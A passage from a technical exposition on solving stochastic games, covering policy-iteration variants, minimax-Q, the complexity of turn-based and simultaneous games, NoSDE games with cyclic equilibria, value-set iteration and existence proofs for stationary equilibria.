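After three updates the residual in the example is about 0.0005, so neither player can gain more than about 0.001 by deviating.

Policy iteration is harder to extend because there are two policies to evaluate. The Hoffman–Karp method fixes Max's policy, computes Min's best response by solving an MDP, and uses the resulting values to improve Max's policy. The value that Max's policy guarantees never decreases from one round to the next, so the method converges. But solving a whole MDP in every round takes a lot of computation.

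Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper method in 1969. It fixes both players' policies, finds their values by solving one set of linear equations, and then updates both policies at once. In the A-or-B game it is much faster:

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500000 | 0.500000 | 0.571429 |
| 2 | 0.555556 | 0.555556 | 0.561555 |
| 3 | 0.560976 | 0.560976 | 0.561553 |

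The first two columns agree because Min's best response to each of Max's policies is to play B, which ends the game at once.

However, the method that needs less computation is not guaranteed to converge. Each player adjusts to values computed from the opponent's old policy, so the updates may not improve anything, and J. van der Wal showed in 1978 that the method can cycle forever. So the cycling problem from the previous section occurs even in zero-sum games.

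### A repair that failed and one that works

In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski published a fix with a proof that it converges. Their method moves from the current values toward the new ones, searching for a step short enough to reduce the sum of squared residuals sufficiently. If every step reduces this error, the method can't cycle. Badger and colleagues found a gap in the proof because such a step may not exist.

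The counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.6. In state 1, Max gets about −0.71, and Min chooses to move to state 2 or state 3. The game then stays there forever, and Max gets −0.5 at every step in state 2 or 0.5 at every step in state 3. Max has no real choice in any state, and Min should obviously choose state 2.

If the starting guess is 0 everywhere, Min's two actions look equally good. Suppose the method picks state 3. The values of that policy are 0.04, −1.25 and 1.25, so the method searches for a step from the guess towards them. But any such step makes state 2 look worse for Max than state 3, so Min's best action switches and the error in state 1 grows. A step a fraction $\beta$ of the way changes the total squared error from 1 to about $1+0.12\beta+1.13\beta^2$. This is above 1 for every positive $\beta$, so the search for a shorter step never ends.

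The safeguard meant to prevent endless loops causes one in this example. Ordinary policy iteration takes the full step, finds that state 2 is better for Min, and finishes in the next round.

Badger and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI). It first tries Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's fast step. If the residual doesn't fall by at least the factor $\gamma$, apart from a small allowance for numerical error, RCPI either repairs the new values with a few rounds of value iteration or discards them and updates the old values. It therefore makes at least as much progress per round as value iteration does in the worst case.

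On test games with 200 to 1,000 states, RCPI had a median running time of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253.0 for value iteration. The unsafeguarded method also took 2.3 seconds, so the guarantee added almost no running time. In tests on robust MDPs, a related model in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities, RCPI was about 280 times as fast as value iteration on large inventory problems but only about twice as fast on a large gambling problem. The tests on large problems didn't include Hoffman–Karp, which took 0.5 seconds on small games, compared with 0.3 for RCPI.

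### Learning the value from play

All these methods need the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in his 1994 paper on soccer, learns from experience instead. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ for every state and pair of actions. When the players choose $a$ and $b$, Max receives $r$ and play moves to $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a,b)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\operatorname{val}Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big],$$

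where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is a random sample of the quantity inside Shapley's update, so the estimates converge to the right values if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

Minimax-Q requires observing the opponent's actions, but it makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses them. The opponent can change its policy during learning without changing the target, because $\operatorname{val}$ is always computed against the worst case. For the same reason, minimax-Q never learns to exploit a weak opponent. It also has to solve a matrix game at each update and may need many visits to rarely reached states, so it makes sense mainly when no model of the game is available.

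### How hard are turn-based games?

For a fixed discount factor, value iteration computes good approximations in polynomial time. The problem is harder when the discount factor is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1. Linear programming solved this harder problem for MDPs, but it stayed open for turn-based games for decades, until November 2026.

Computer scientists have studied this question through several related games, in which the players move a token along the arrows of a graph:

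- In a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992, some points belong to Max, some to Min, and some choose the next arrow at random. Max wants the token to reach a target.
- In a mean-payoff game, each arrow has a reward, and Max wants a high long-run average. The standard version has no random points.
- In a parity game, each point has a whole number. Max wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. Such games arise when engineers check whether a system meets its specification whatever its environment does.

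A fast method for one kind of game often gives a fast method for another. Replacing each number $p$ in a parity game with the reward $(-n)^p$, where $n$ is the number of points, gives a mean-payoff game, because the largest recurring number then dominates the average. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that simple stochastic games, turn-based discounted games and stochastic mean-payoff games are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

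These games have long seemed unlikely to be NP-hard. If the value is at least a given number, Max's optimal deterministic policy is a short proof of this, since anyone can fix that policy and solve the resulting MDP for Min. If the value is lower, Min's optimal policy is a proof in the same way. Deciding whether the value is at least a given number is therefore in both NP and coNP, the matching class for "no" answers, and most researchers doubt that any NP-hard problem is in both.

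The problem of finding the values also belongs to UEOPL ("unique end of potential line"), a small part of PPAD. The network in a PPAD problem may contain many paths, but the network in a UEOPL problem has only one, and a number that increases along the path measures progress. This extra structure made it plausible that a fast algorithm exists, but did not provide one.

As of July 2026, the best general method was a randomised form of policy iteration that removes actions at random and puts them back later. With $n$ states and $m\ge2n$ actions, it takes $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$ time, which is far less than trying every policy would take but still grows faster than any polynomial.

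Calude, Jain and colleagues had already given a faster method for parity games in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*. It solves a game with $n$ points and $m$ different numbers in $O(n^{\log m+6})$ steps. This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the input size. When $n=1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

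### The algorithms of October and November 2026

In October, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for the other games too, as part of a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that Fortnow (2026) described the next morning in *Open No More*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the group of manuscripts on these problems as "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games". The group's algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games is deterministic and finds every state with a non-negative value in $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the input.

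At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar bound by a more general method. They studied how fast the fixed point of a contraction can be found, without relying on the details of the game. Value iteration is slow when $\gamma$ is near 1 because each update barely moves the guess. With a single state, an easy alternative is to repeatedly halve an interval that contains the value. In the A-or-B game, an update moves the guess 0.5 up to 0.556 and the guess 0.6 down to 0.565, so the value lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Halving this interval repeatedly adds a decimal digit every three or four steps, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

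With many states, an update is certain to point the right way only for the state whose guess is furthest from its true value. In any other state, errors in other states' guesses may make the update point the wrong way, and nobody knows in advance which state is furthest off.

Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that is sure to contain the true values and shrink every side by an eighth in each round. To decide which face to move inwards, their algorithm splits the states into two halves, solves a smaller problem for each half, and combines many weak answers by majority vote. For a game with $d\ge2$ states and target accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of steps is at most about

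$$\Big(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(\log^2 d)}.$$

OpenAI's October algorithms rely on the fact that raising one state's value never lowers another's updated value. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm doesn't need this property. It also covers simultaneous-move games, whose values it approximates to any desired accuracy. Soleymani and Farina noted that a polynomial-time version would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games and the games equivalent to them.

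That version came within weeks. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses a search procedure from OpenAI's manuscript of 24 November on linear programming to find approximate fixed points in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of digits required and $\log\frac1{1-\gamma}$. Together with known reductions, this solves simple stochastic games exactly in polynomial time, and therefore also turn-based discounted games, mean-payoff games and parity games. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the major results of that week.

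Lu and colleagues prove a stronger bound for games with few random points. When there are none, their algorithm for discounted games is strongly polynomial, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. The algorithm updates both players' policies in each round, as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak did, but it can't cycle. It tracks a lower bound on the true value, which Max's current policy guarantees, and an upper bound, which Min's current policy imposes. Each round at least halves the largest gap between the bounds. The gap's possible sizes fall into a limited number of ranges, so it must be zero after polynomially many rounds.

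The algorithm replaces a random point with an endpoint of unknown value and then works out that value. Each additional random point roughly squares the running time, so with $k$ random points and a graph of size $N$, the total is $N^{O(2^k)}$. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$ but far too slow in practice when there are more than a few random points.

### How hard are simultaneous games?

The exact value of a discounted game with simultaneous moves may be irrational, so the natural task is to approximate it. The fixed-point method of Lu and colleagues does this in polynomial time, because a linear programme computes each of Shapley's updates. If the approximation is accurate enough, the resulting matrix games also give stationary policies as close to equilibrium as desired. The computational question therefore has almost the same answer for discounted zero-sum games as for MDPs.

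Long-run average rewards are much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) studies them alongside reachability games, in which both players move at once and Max tries to reach a target. The paper lists simple stochastic games as lacking a polynomial-time algorithm. The November results have made that out of date, but the paper's results on simultaneous moves still hold.

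Asadi and Chatterjee show that approximating the value in both kinds of game is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In reachability games, nearly optimal policies may need probabilities as small as $1/2^{2^n}$. For $n=30$, the denominator has over 300 million digits, so a policy written out in the usual way is too long to check quickly. With average rewards, a nearly optimal policy may need unlimited memory, as in a small game called the Big Match. Approximating the average by a discounted game doesn't directly give a polynomial-time method, because the discount factor $\gamma$ may have to be within about $1/2^{2^n}$ of 1, which makes even $\log\frac1{1-\gamma}$ exponentially large.

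Deciding exactly whether the value reaches a given threshold looks harder still. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that for reachability and average-reward games, it is at least as hard as deciding whether the final number computed by a certain kind of program is positive. The program starts from 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies earlier results. Repeated squaring lets even a short program produce numbers too long to write out, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the sign.

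Average rewards also cause difficulty in turn-based games, where knowing the values may not be enough to find an optimal policy. Suppose Max can stay in state 1 for a reward of 0 or move to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Both states have a value of 1 because a delay does not change the long-run average. Staying therefore looks as good as moving, since it leads to a state with the same value, but a player who always stays gets 0. In a discounted game, the delay would lower the value, so the values would show that moving is better. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that a fast method for recovering optimal policies from the values of deterministic mean-payoff games would also give a fast way to solve the games from scratch.

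## Why values do not determine policies when rewards differ

In MDPs and discounted zero-sum games, each player can derive an optimal policy from the values of the states. In 2005 Greenwald and colleagues showed that this method can fail when the players' rewards are neither identical nor opposed. Their example is a game with two players, two states, two actions and no chance events.

### A game with no deterministic equilibrium

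Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. "Keep" leaves the game in the same state, and "send" moves it to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

| Choice | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends from state 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends from state 2 | 0 | 0 |

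Player 1 does best when the game is in state 2 and player 2 keeps. Player 2 gets its largest reward each time player 1 sends, so it has a reason to return the game to player 1. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 faces the same MDP that illustrated the Bellman equation earlier, where sending was worth 9 and keeping was worth 4.

Each player has two deterministic stationary policies, which makes four pairs. In every pair, one player wants to change. The values below are that player's own, in the state where it chooses:

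| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who wants to change | Value now | Value after changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Keep | Player 2, to send | 4 | 5.14 |
| Send | Send | Player 1, to keep | 0 | 4 |
| Keep | Send | Player 2, to keep | 0 | 4 |
| Keep | Keep | Player 1, to send | 4 | 9 |

The 5.14 in the first row comes from a reward of 3 at every second step, starting one step from now: $\tfrac34\cdot3/(1-\tfrac9{16})=36/7$. Each change leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first, so the players cycle through the rows forever.

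Greenwald and colleagues call such games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty") games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Their definition covers two-player, two-state, turn-based games with deterministic transitions and at most two actions per player.

### The equilibrium in random policies

Suppose player 1 sends with probability $p$ and player 2 sends with probability $q$. If either player's policy were deterministic, the other would strictly prefer one of its actions, as the table shows, and playing that action would give one of the four unstable pairs. So in a stable pair both players must randomise, and a player randomises only if its two actions are worth the same to it.

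Take player 1 first. Keeping forever is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34)=4$, so $V_1(1)=4$. Sending earns nothing now and leads to state 2, so indifference requires $\tfrac34V_1(2)=4$, or $V_1(2)=\tfrac{16}3$. What state 2 is worth to player 1 depends on player 2. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets $3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}3=7$. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets $\tfrac34\cdot4=3$. Therefore

$$7(1-q)+3q=\tfrac{16}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac{5}{12}.$$

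The calculation for player 2 is similar. Keeping forever is worth 4 to it, so indifference requires $V_2(1)=\tfrac{16}3$. In state 1, player 2 gets $3+\tfrac34\cdot4=6$ if player 1 sends and $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}3=4$ if player 1 keeps, so

$$6p+4(1-p)=\tfrac{16}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This is the game's only stationary equilibrium if "equilibrium" means perfect equilibrium. If play always starts in state 1, "player 1 keeps, player 2 sends" is also a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on an empty threat, because player 2 would rather keep if the game reached state 2. Greenwald and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium.

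Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the players have nothing to conceal, because they never choose at the same time and each sees the state and every earlier move. Player 2 must still send exactly 5/12 of the time, because that frequency makes player 1 indifferent in state 1. This indifference allows player 1 to mix in the proportion that makes player 2 indifferent. Player 2's own rewards do not determine the 5/12, since it gets 4 whatever it does.

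### Two games with the same Q-values

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be what player $i$ gets if the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow the equilibrium from then on. In a turn-based game only one player's action matters, so the whole table has eight numbers:

| Choice | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends from state 1 | 4 | 6 |
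| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends from state 2 | 3 | 4 |

This table shows that player 2 is indifferent in state 2. Any probability of sending is therefore a best response, and the table alone gives no reason to choose 5/12.

The Q-values do not determine the policy, as a small change to the game shows. Player 1 now gets 1 more when it sends, and 1 more when player 2 keeps. Keeping in state 1 is still worth 4 to player 1. Sending now earns 1 immediately, so for player 1 to be indifferent, state 2 must be worth less to it than before: $1+\tfrac34V_1(2)=4$ gives $V_1(2)=4$. When player 2 keeps, player 1 gets $4+\tfrac34\cdot4$, which is still 7. All eight Q-values are the same as in the original game, but $V_1(2)=7-4q$ must now equal 4, so player 2 must send with probability $q=3/4$.

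A Q-value is an immediate reward plus a discounted future value, and the two games split the same sum differently. The talk slides *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) replace the change of 1 with a general change of $x$. For every $x$ between −1 and 7/4, the Q-values stay the same, the game has no deterministic equilibrium, and player 2's equilibrium probability of sending is $\tfrac5{12}+\tfrac x3$. So infinitely many games share these Q-values, and no two of them have the same equilibrium. The general theorem is that for every NoSDE game there is another game with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium and different state values.

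A method that computes a policy from Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong about at least one of them. This limitation applies to the best-known multi-agent extensions of Q-learning, the standard way for a single agent to learn Q-values from experience. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) introduces Nash-Q, in which each agent keeps Q-values for every joint action and assumes that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game defined by the current Q-values. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) uses a correlated equilibrium instead, though the difference doesn't matter in a turn-based game.

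Greenwald and colleagues note in a footnote that an algorithm might get around the theorem if it stored state values as well as Q-values and derived its policy from both. They knew of no such algorithm and left the idea for others. It would work in this game if the stored values were correct, since solving $7-4q=V_1(2)$ gives 5/12 for the first game and 3/4 for the second. A planner that knows the rewards could even recover $V_1(2)$ from the Q-values by subtraction. The theorem is therefore about the information missing from a table of Q-values, and it leaves open whether a richer kind of value iteration could succeed. Such a method would still have to find the correct values, which the usual updates also fail to do.

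### Why the updates never settle

In a general-sum game, each round of value iteration picks an equilibrium of the matrix game in each state and uses its payoffs as the new value estimates. In a turn-based game, the player who moves simply takes its better action.

Value iteration converges for MDPs and zero-sum games because the update is a contraction. With general rewards it isn't, because an arbitrarily small change in the guessed values can cause a large change in a player's updated value. Suppose player 1 is almost indifferent between keep and send in state 1. A tiny change in the guess can switch its choice from keep to send. Player 1's own value barely moves, but player 2's value jumps from about 4 to about 6. This can't happen in a team game, where both players have the same value, or in a zero-sum game, where their values are opposite, because a switch that barely affects one player's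 value barely affects the other's.

Starting from zero, the first seven updates choose these actions:

| Update | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Send | Keep |
| 3 | Send | Send |
| 4 | Keep | Send |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | Send | Keep |

After that, the same five pairs repeat forever in the order of the best-response cycle. No player is ever exactly indifferent, so the rule for choosing among several equilibria makes no difference. Greenwald and colleagues therefore prove that, from this starting point, the values do not converge to those of the stationary equilibrium under any selection rule.

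Starting with the correct values doesn't help much. The common "utilitarian" rule chooses the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Given the equilibrium's own Q-values, it breaks player 1's tie in favour of sending (a total of 4 + 6 against 4 + 4) and player 2's in favour of keeping (7 + 4 against 3 + 4), so the next guess is wrong. For this rule, the negative result holds in every NoSDE game and from every starting guess.

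Two older rules by Littman, "Friend" and "Foe", always converge, but in this game neither converges to an equilibrium. Under Friend, each player assumes the other will help it as much as possible, so both send, but player 1 would do better by keeping. Under Foe, each player assumes the other will hurt it as much as possible, so both keep, but player 1 would do better by sending.

This does not contradict Hu and Wellman's theorem about Nash-Q, because the NoSDE game does not meet the theorem's strong conditions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states them, either every matrix game that arises during learning must have a joint action that is best for all agents, or every one must have a saddle-point equilibrium, and the agents must always use equilibria of that kind. At a saddle point, a deviation by one player never hurts the other. Neither condition holds in every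 update of the NoSDE game. Update 2 violates the saddle-point condition, because both players want player 1 to send, but player 2 would lose if player 1 kept instead. In update 4, player 1 wants to keep and player 2 wants it to send, so no joint action is best for both.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Hu and Wellman tested two small grid games that violate them. Learning always converged in the first, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values. It sometimes failed in the second, which has three, probably because agents can choose different equilibria in their updates. That explanation doesn't apply to the failure in the NoSDE game, which has only one stationary equilibrium.

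Researchers still have to work around this problem. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) extends Nash value iteration to games with uncertain transitions. Its convergence proof needs extra assumptions because Nash value iteration can fail even when the transitions are known. Those assumptions hold for cooperative games, among others.

### Cyclic equilibria

The $t$-th update finds the right first move for a game that ends after $t$ steps, so the policies from the first $t$ updates, played in reverse order, form an equilibrium of that game. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, observe that this kind of backward calculation fails when the game has no last step and the policies must be stationary.

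Greenwald and colleagues suggest reading the output instead as a cyclic policy, which is a finite list of stationary policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ that the players follow in order, returning to $\pi_1$ after $\pi_k$. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage, in any state. The values at stage $j$ satisfy the usual equations, except that the next state is valued at stage $j+1$. A stationary equilibrium is the case $k=1$. The general definition allows correlated play, in which a referee with a clock recommends joint actions. The Nash version requires the players to randomise independently.

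A cyclic policy is Markov, so it does not respond to what anyone has done. It continues through its list even after a defection, which a player following tit-for-tat would punish.

In the NoSDE game, reversing the five repeating updates gives a cyclic equilibrium. The numbers are each player's value for its two actions, in its own state, once the updates have settled into the cycle:

| Stage | Player 1 | Keep | Send | Player 2 | Keep | Send |
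|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | 5.19 | 5.13 | Keeps | 4.37 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Keeps | 5.59 | 3.84 | Keeps | 4.49 | 3.49 |
| 3 | Keeps | 6.12 | 3.43 | Sends | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| 4 | Sends | 5.57 | 6.82 | Sends | 4.21 | 4.71 |
| 5 | Sends | 4.89 | 6.10 | Keeps | 4.28 | 1.96 |

Every choice in the table is strictly better than the alternative, so neither player needs to randomise. After a few steps, the game repeats a five-step cycle. It spends four steps in state 2, where player 2 keeps three times and then sends, and player 1 sends it back on the fifth. Player 1's reward averages 1.8 per step and player 2's averages 1.2. In the stationary equilibrium, the long-run averages are about 1.21 and 1.13, so both players do better here when their choices depend on a clock.

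To find a cycle in general, the method compares the final values with those from earlier rounds and looks for a close match. If the final values differ from those $k$ rounds earlier by at most $\varepsilon$, the last $k$ policies in reverse order form a cyclic equilibrium in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating. Because the values are bounded, those from two different rounds must eventually be as close as desired, so value iteration always finds an approximate cyclic equilibrium. Greenwald and colleagues could not say how many rounds this takes or how long the cycle will be. For NoSDE games with the utilitarian rule, they prove that value iteration finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

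The length of the cycle can be a problem. In a second example by Greenwald and colleagues, two players pass a decision back and forth until one of them quits. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. A prefers to wait for B to quit only if the wait is short enough that the discounted reward of 2 is still worth more than 1. The cycle has 4 stages with a discount factor of 2/3, 8 with 0.9, and 693,149 with 0.999999, and in nearly all of those 693,149 stages both players pass. By contrast, a stationary policy for this game consists of two probabilities.

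*Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) had already presented a three-player game with cycles of this kind. The game's only equilibria are cyclic, and it has no stationary equilibrium, even an approximate one. The discounted games here always have a stationary equilibrium, but value iteration can fail to find one.

### How often value iteration fails

A single game might be an exception, so Greenwald and colleagues tested randomly generated games. In the turn-based tests, player 1 chose in odd-numbered states and player 2 in even-numbered ones. They generated 1,000 games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, or 36,000 in all. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each action led deterministically to a randomly chosen state, and the discount factor was 0.75.

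They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on each game. They counted the result as a stationary equilibrium if the last two sets of values differed by at most 0.0001, and as a cycle if the values instead repeated to the same accuracy with a period of at most 100.

Most games converged to a stationary equilibrium, and no setting had more than about 120 failures per 1,000. Of the games that failed, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and these made up to 5% of the total. The other failures count more against the method, because value iteration missed a deterministic stationary equilibrium that existed. Value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99% of the games, which leaves about four exceptions if a stationary equilibrium counts as a cycle of length one.

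Failures were more common in games with simultaneous moves. Greenwald and colleagues drew 100 games per setting and tried eight update rules, including Friend, Foe and five versions of correlated equilibrium. The rules reached a stationary equilibrium less often in games with more states, probably because larger games are more likely to contain a group of states that cycles. With 10 states and 3 actions, all eight failed on 26% of the games. The utilitarian rule still reached a cycle about 99% of the time.

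These figures are good evidence that value iteration normally produces cycles when it fails to converge. They are weaker evidence about patient players, because cycles are short at a discount factor of 0.75, and the example with 693,149 stages would have counted as a failure under the 100-stage limit. Games with random rewards are also unrepresentative of the games people care about, although Greenwald and colleagues report cycles in a model of automated price-setting too.

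### Keeping more than one set of values

A method can avoid the theorem's limitation by using more than the current Q-values. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) tried this on the same NoSDE game in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*. In each state they ran a no-regret algorithm, whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. They gave it the Q-values from every round, so its choices depend on the whole history of Q-values.

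Kash and colleagues tested six algorithms, two of which reached the stationary equilibrium, where player 1 sends 2/3 of the time. The average policies of the other four settled on different probabilities. The average Q-values converged to the equilibrium values for all six, so four algorithms learned the right Q-values but the wrong policy, as the theorem allows. One of the two successful algorithms gives extra weight to the latest round. Its current policy did not settle when that round was counted twice, as its theory prescribes, but did when it was counted four times. Kash and colleagues have no proof of convergence for Markov games, and each agent in their experiments needed to know the other's current policy.

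Another approach is to allow more than one value per state. Suppose the players in the NoSDE game agree that player 1 will always send and player 2 will always keep. From state 1 this is worth 9 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, compared with 4 and 5.33 in the stationary equilibrium. The agreement isn't stable by itself, because player 2 wants to send. But the players can add that if player 2 ever sends, both will switch to the stationary equilibrium for good. Then sending is worth $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}3=4$ to player 2, the same as keeping, so it has no reason to break the agreement. State 1 now has two possible values for each player, depending on past play.

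Building on earlier work by Murray and Gordon, Mac Dermed and Isbell's *Solving Stochastic Games* therefore stores, for each state, the set of all payoffs that some equilibrium can deliver. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) gives a version with full proofs for correlated equilibria that may depend on history. The algorithm starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly discards payoffs that no equilibrium could support, given the current sets for the next states. The update is monotone but not a contraction. Smaller input sets never produce larger output sets, so the sets keep shrinking, and their limit contains exactly the payoffs that equilibria can achieve. In practice the algorithm stops early and accepts small errors, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

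Value-set iteration is a form of dynamic programming for general-sum games. It stores a set of values for each state, where value iteration stores a single number, and players who follow its policies have to remember what happened earlier in the game. Garrido-Merchán therefore goes too far in concluding, from the 2005 theorem and later hardness results, that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum games. The conclusion is fair for methods that keep one value per state and return a stationary policy.

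## When a stationary equilibrium exists

The game in the previous section has no deterministic equilibrium, but it does have one in random policies. In separate 1964 papers, A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi proved that every finite discounted Markov game has a stationary Nash equilibrium if policies can be random. The theorem holds for any number of agents and any rewards, and each agent may have its own discount factor. The equilibrium is also perfect, so it contains no empty threats.

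### The proof

The idea is to find a joint policy that is a best response to itself.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all joint stationary policies. This set is closed, bounded, and convex. Convexity means that averaging two joint policies state by state gives another joint policy.

The best-reply map $B$ sends each $\pi$ in $\Pi$ to the set $B(\pi)$ of joint policies $\sigma$ in which every $\sigma_i$ is optimal, from every state, for the MDP that agent $i$ faces when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. $B(\pi)$ is never empty because every finite discounted MDP has an optimal stationary policy. A perfect equilibrium is a joint policy $\pi$ with $\pi\in B(\pi)$.

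The proof needs two properties of this map. First, each set $B(\pi)$ is convex. A stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when it puts all its probability on actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's equation. If two policies do this, so does any weighted average of them.

This step would fail if best responses only had to be optimal from the starting state. Suppose the discount factor is 1/2. In state 1, an agent can stop and get 1, or get nothing and go on to state 2. In state 2, it can take a reward of 2 or leave it, and then the game ends. "Stop in state 1, leave in state 2" and "go on, then take" are both optimal from state 1, with value 1. Under their average, the agent stops with probability 1/2 in state 1 and takes the reward with probability 1/2 in state 2, which is worth only $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$. Requiring optimality in state 2 as well rules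 out the first policy, because leaving the reward is not optimal there.

The second property is a form of continuity. If joint policies $\pi^k$ converge to $\pi$, and best replies $\sigma^k\in B(\pi^k)$ converge to $\sigma$, then $\sigma\in B(\pi)$. This holds because an agent's averaged rewards and transitions depend continuously on the other agents' policies, and with $\gamma<1$ so does the value of every policy. Since no alternative does better than $\sigma^k_i$ against $\pi^k$ for any $k$, none does better than $\sigma_i$ against $\pi$.

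Best replies can still jump. In the keep-or-send game, player 1's best reply switches from sending to keeping as player 2's probability of sending passes 5/12. But at exactly 5/12, both actions and all their mixtures are best replies, so the graph of best replies has no gap there.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem completes the argument. If a map with this kind of continuity assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, then some point belongs to its own image. In this game, that point is a perfect equilibrium, even if players can deviate to policies that use the full history. With one state and a discount factor of 0, the existence result reduces to John Nash's theorem that every finite matrix game has an equilibrium.

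### What the theorem leaves out

Unlike the contraction in Shapley's proof for zero-sum games, Kakutani's theorem provides neither uniqueness nor a method of computation.

An equilibrium may not be unique. The café example has three: both friends go to the good café, both go to the bad one, or each goes to the good one with probability 1/11, which gives them an average payoff of only 10/11. Applying the best-reply map repeatedly doesn't always lead to an equilibrium, and in the keep-or-send game it cycles. A program also can't always write down an equilibrium exactly, because the probabilities can be irrational, as in the A-or-B game.

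A recent proof uses a different method to show that stationary equilibria exist in a larger class of games, called convex Markov games. In these games, an agent's objective depends on its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Ordinary discounted reward is a linear function of these frequencies, but convex Markov games also allow concave functions, which can express aims such as exploring all states evenly or imitating an expert.

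*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) explains why neither of the usual tools works here. The sets of best responses need not be convex, which rules out Kakutani's theorem, and Bellman's equation is no longer readily available. Gemp and colleagues, who introduced these games in 2025, proved existence with a theorem by Gérard Debreu that allows some non-convex sets.

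Barakat and colleagues avoid best responses altogether. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s utility, and let every agent take a small step in the direction that raises its own utility fastest:

$$F(\pi)=\operatorname{Proj}_{\Pi}\big(\pi+\eta\,(\nabla_{\pi_1}u_1,\dots,\nabla_{\pi_n}u_n)\big).$$

The projection moves the result back into the set of valid policies. If the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability, an agent that cannot improve its policy with a small change cannot improve it with a large one. In the single-agent case, this means that step-by-step policy improvement never stops at a suboptimal policy. The fixed points of $F$ are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria. Since $F$ is an ordinary continuous function, it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, which is simpler than Kakutani's.

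The same argument covers ordinary Markov games. It suggests learning by applying $F$ repeatedly, but the existence of an equilibrium again does not guarantee that this converges. Barakat and colleagues prove efficient convergence only when the agents' utilities have a common potential, roughly a single function that rises whenever any agent changes its own policy to raise its utility.

### Infinite action sets and hidden states

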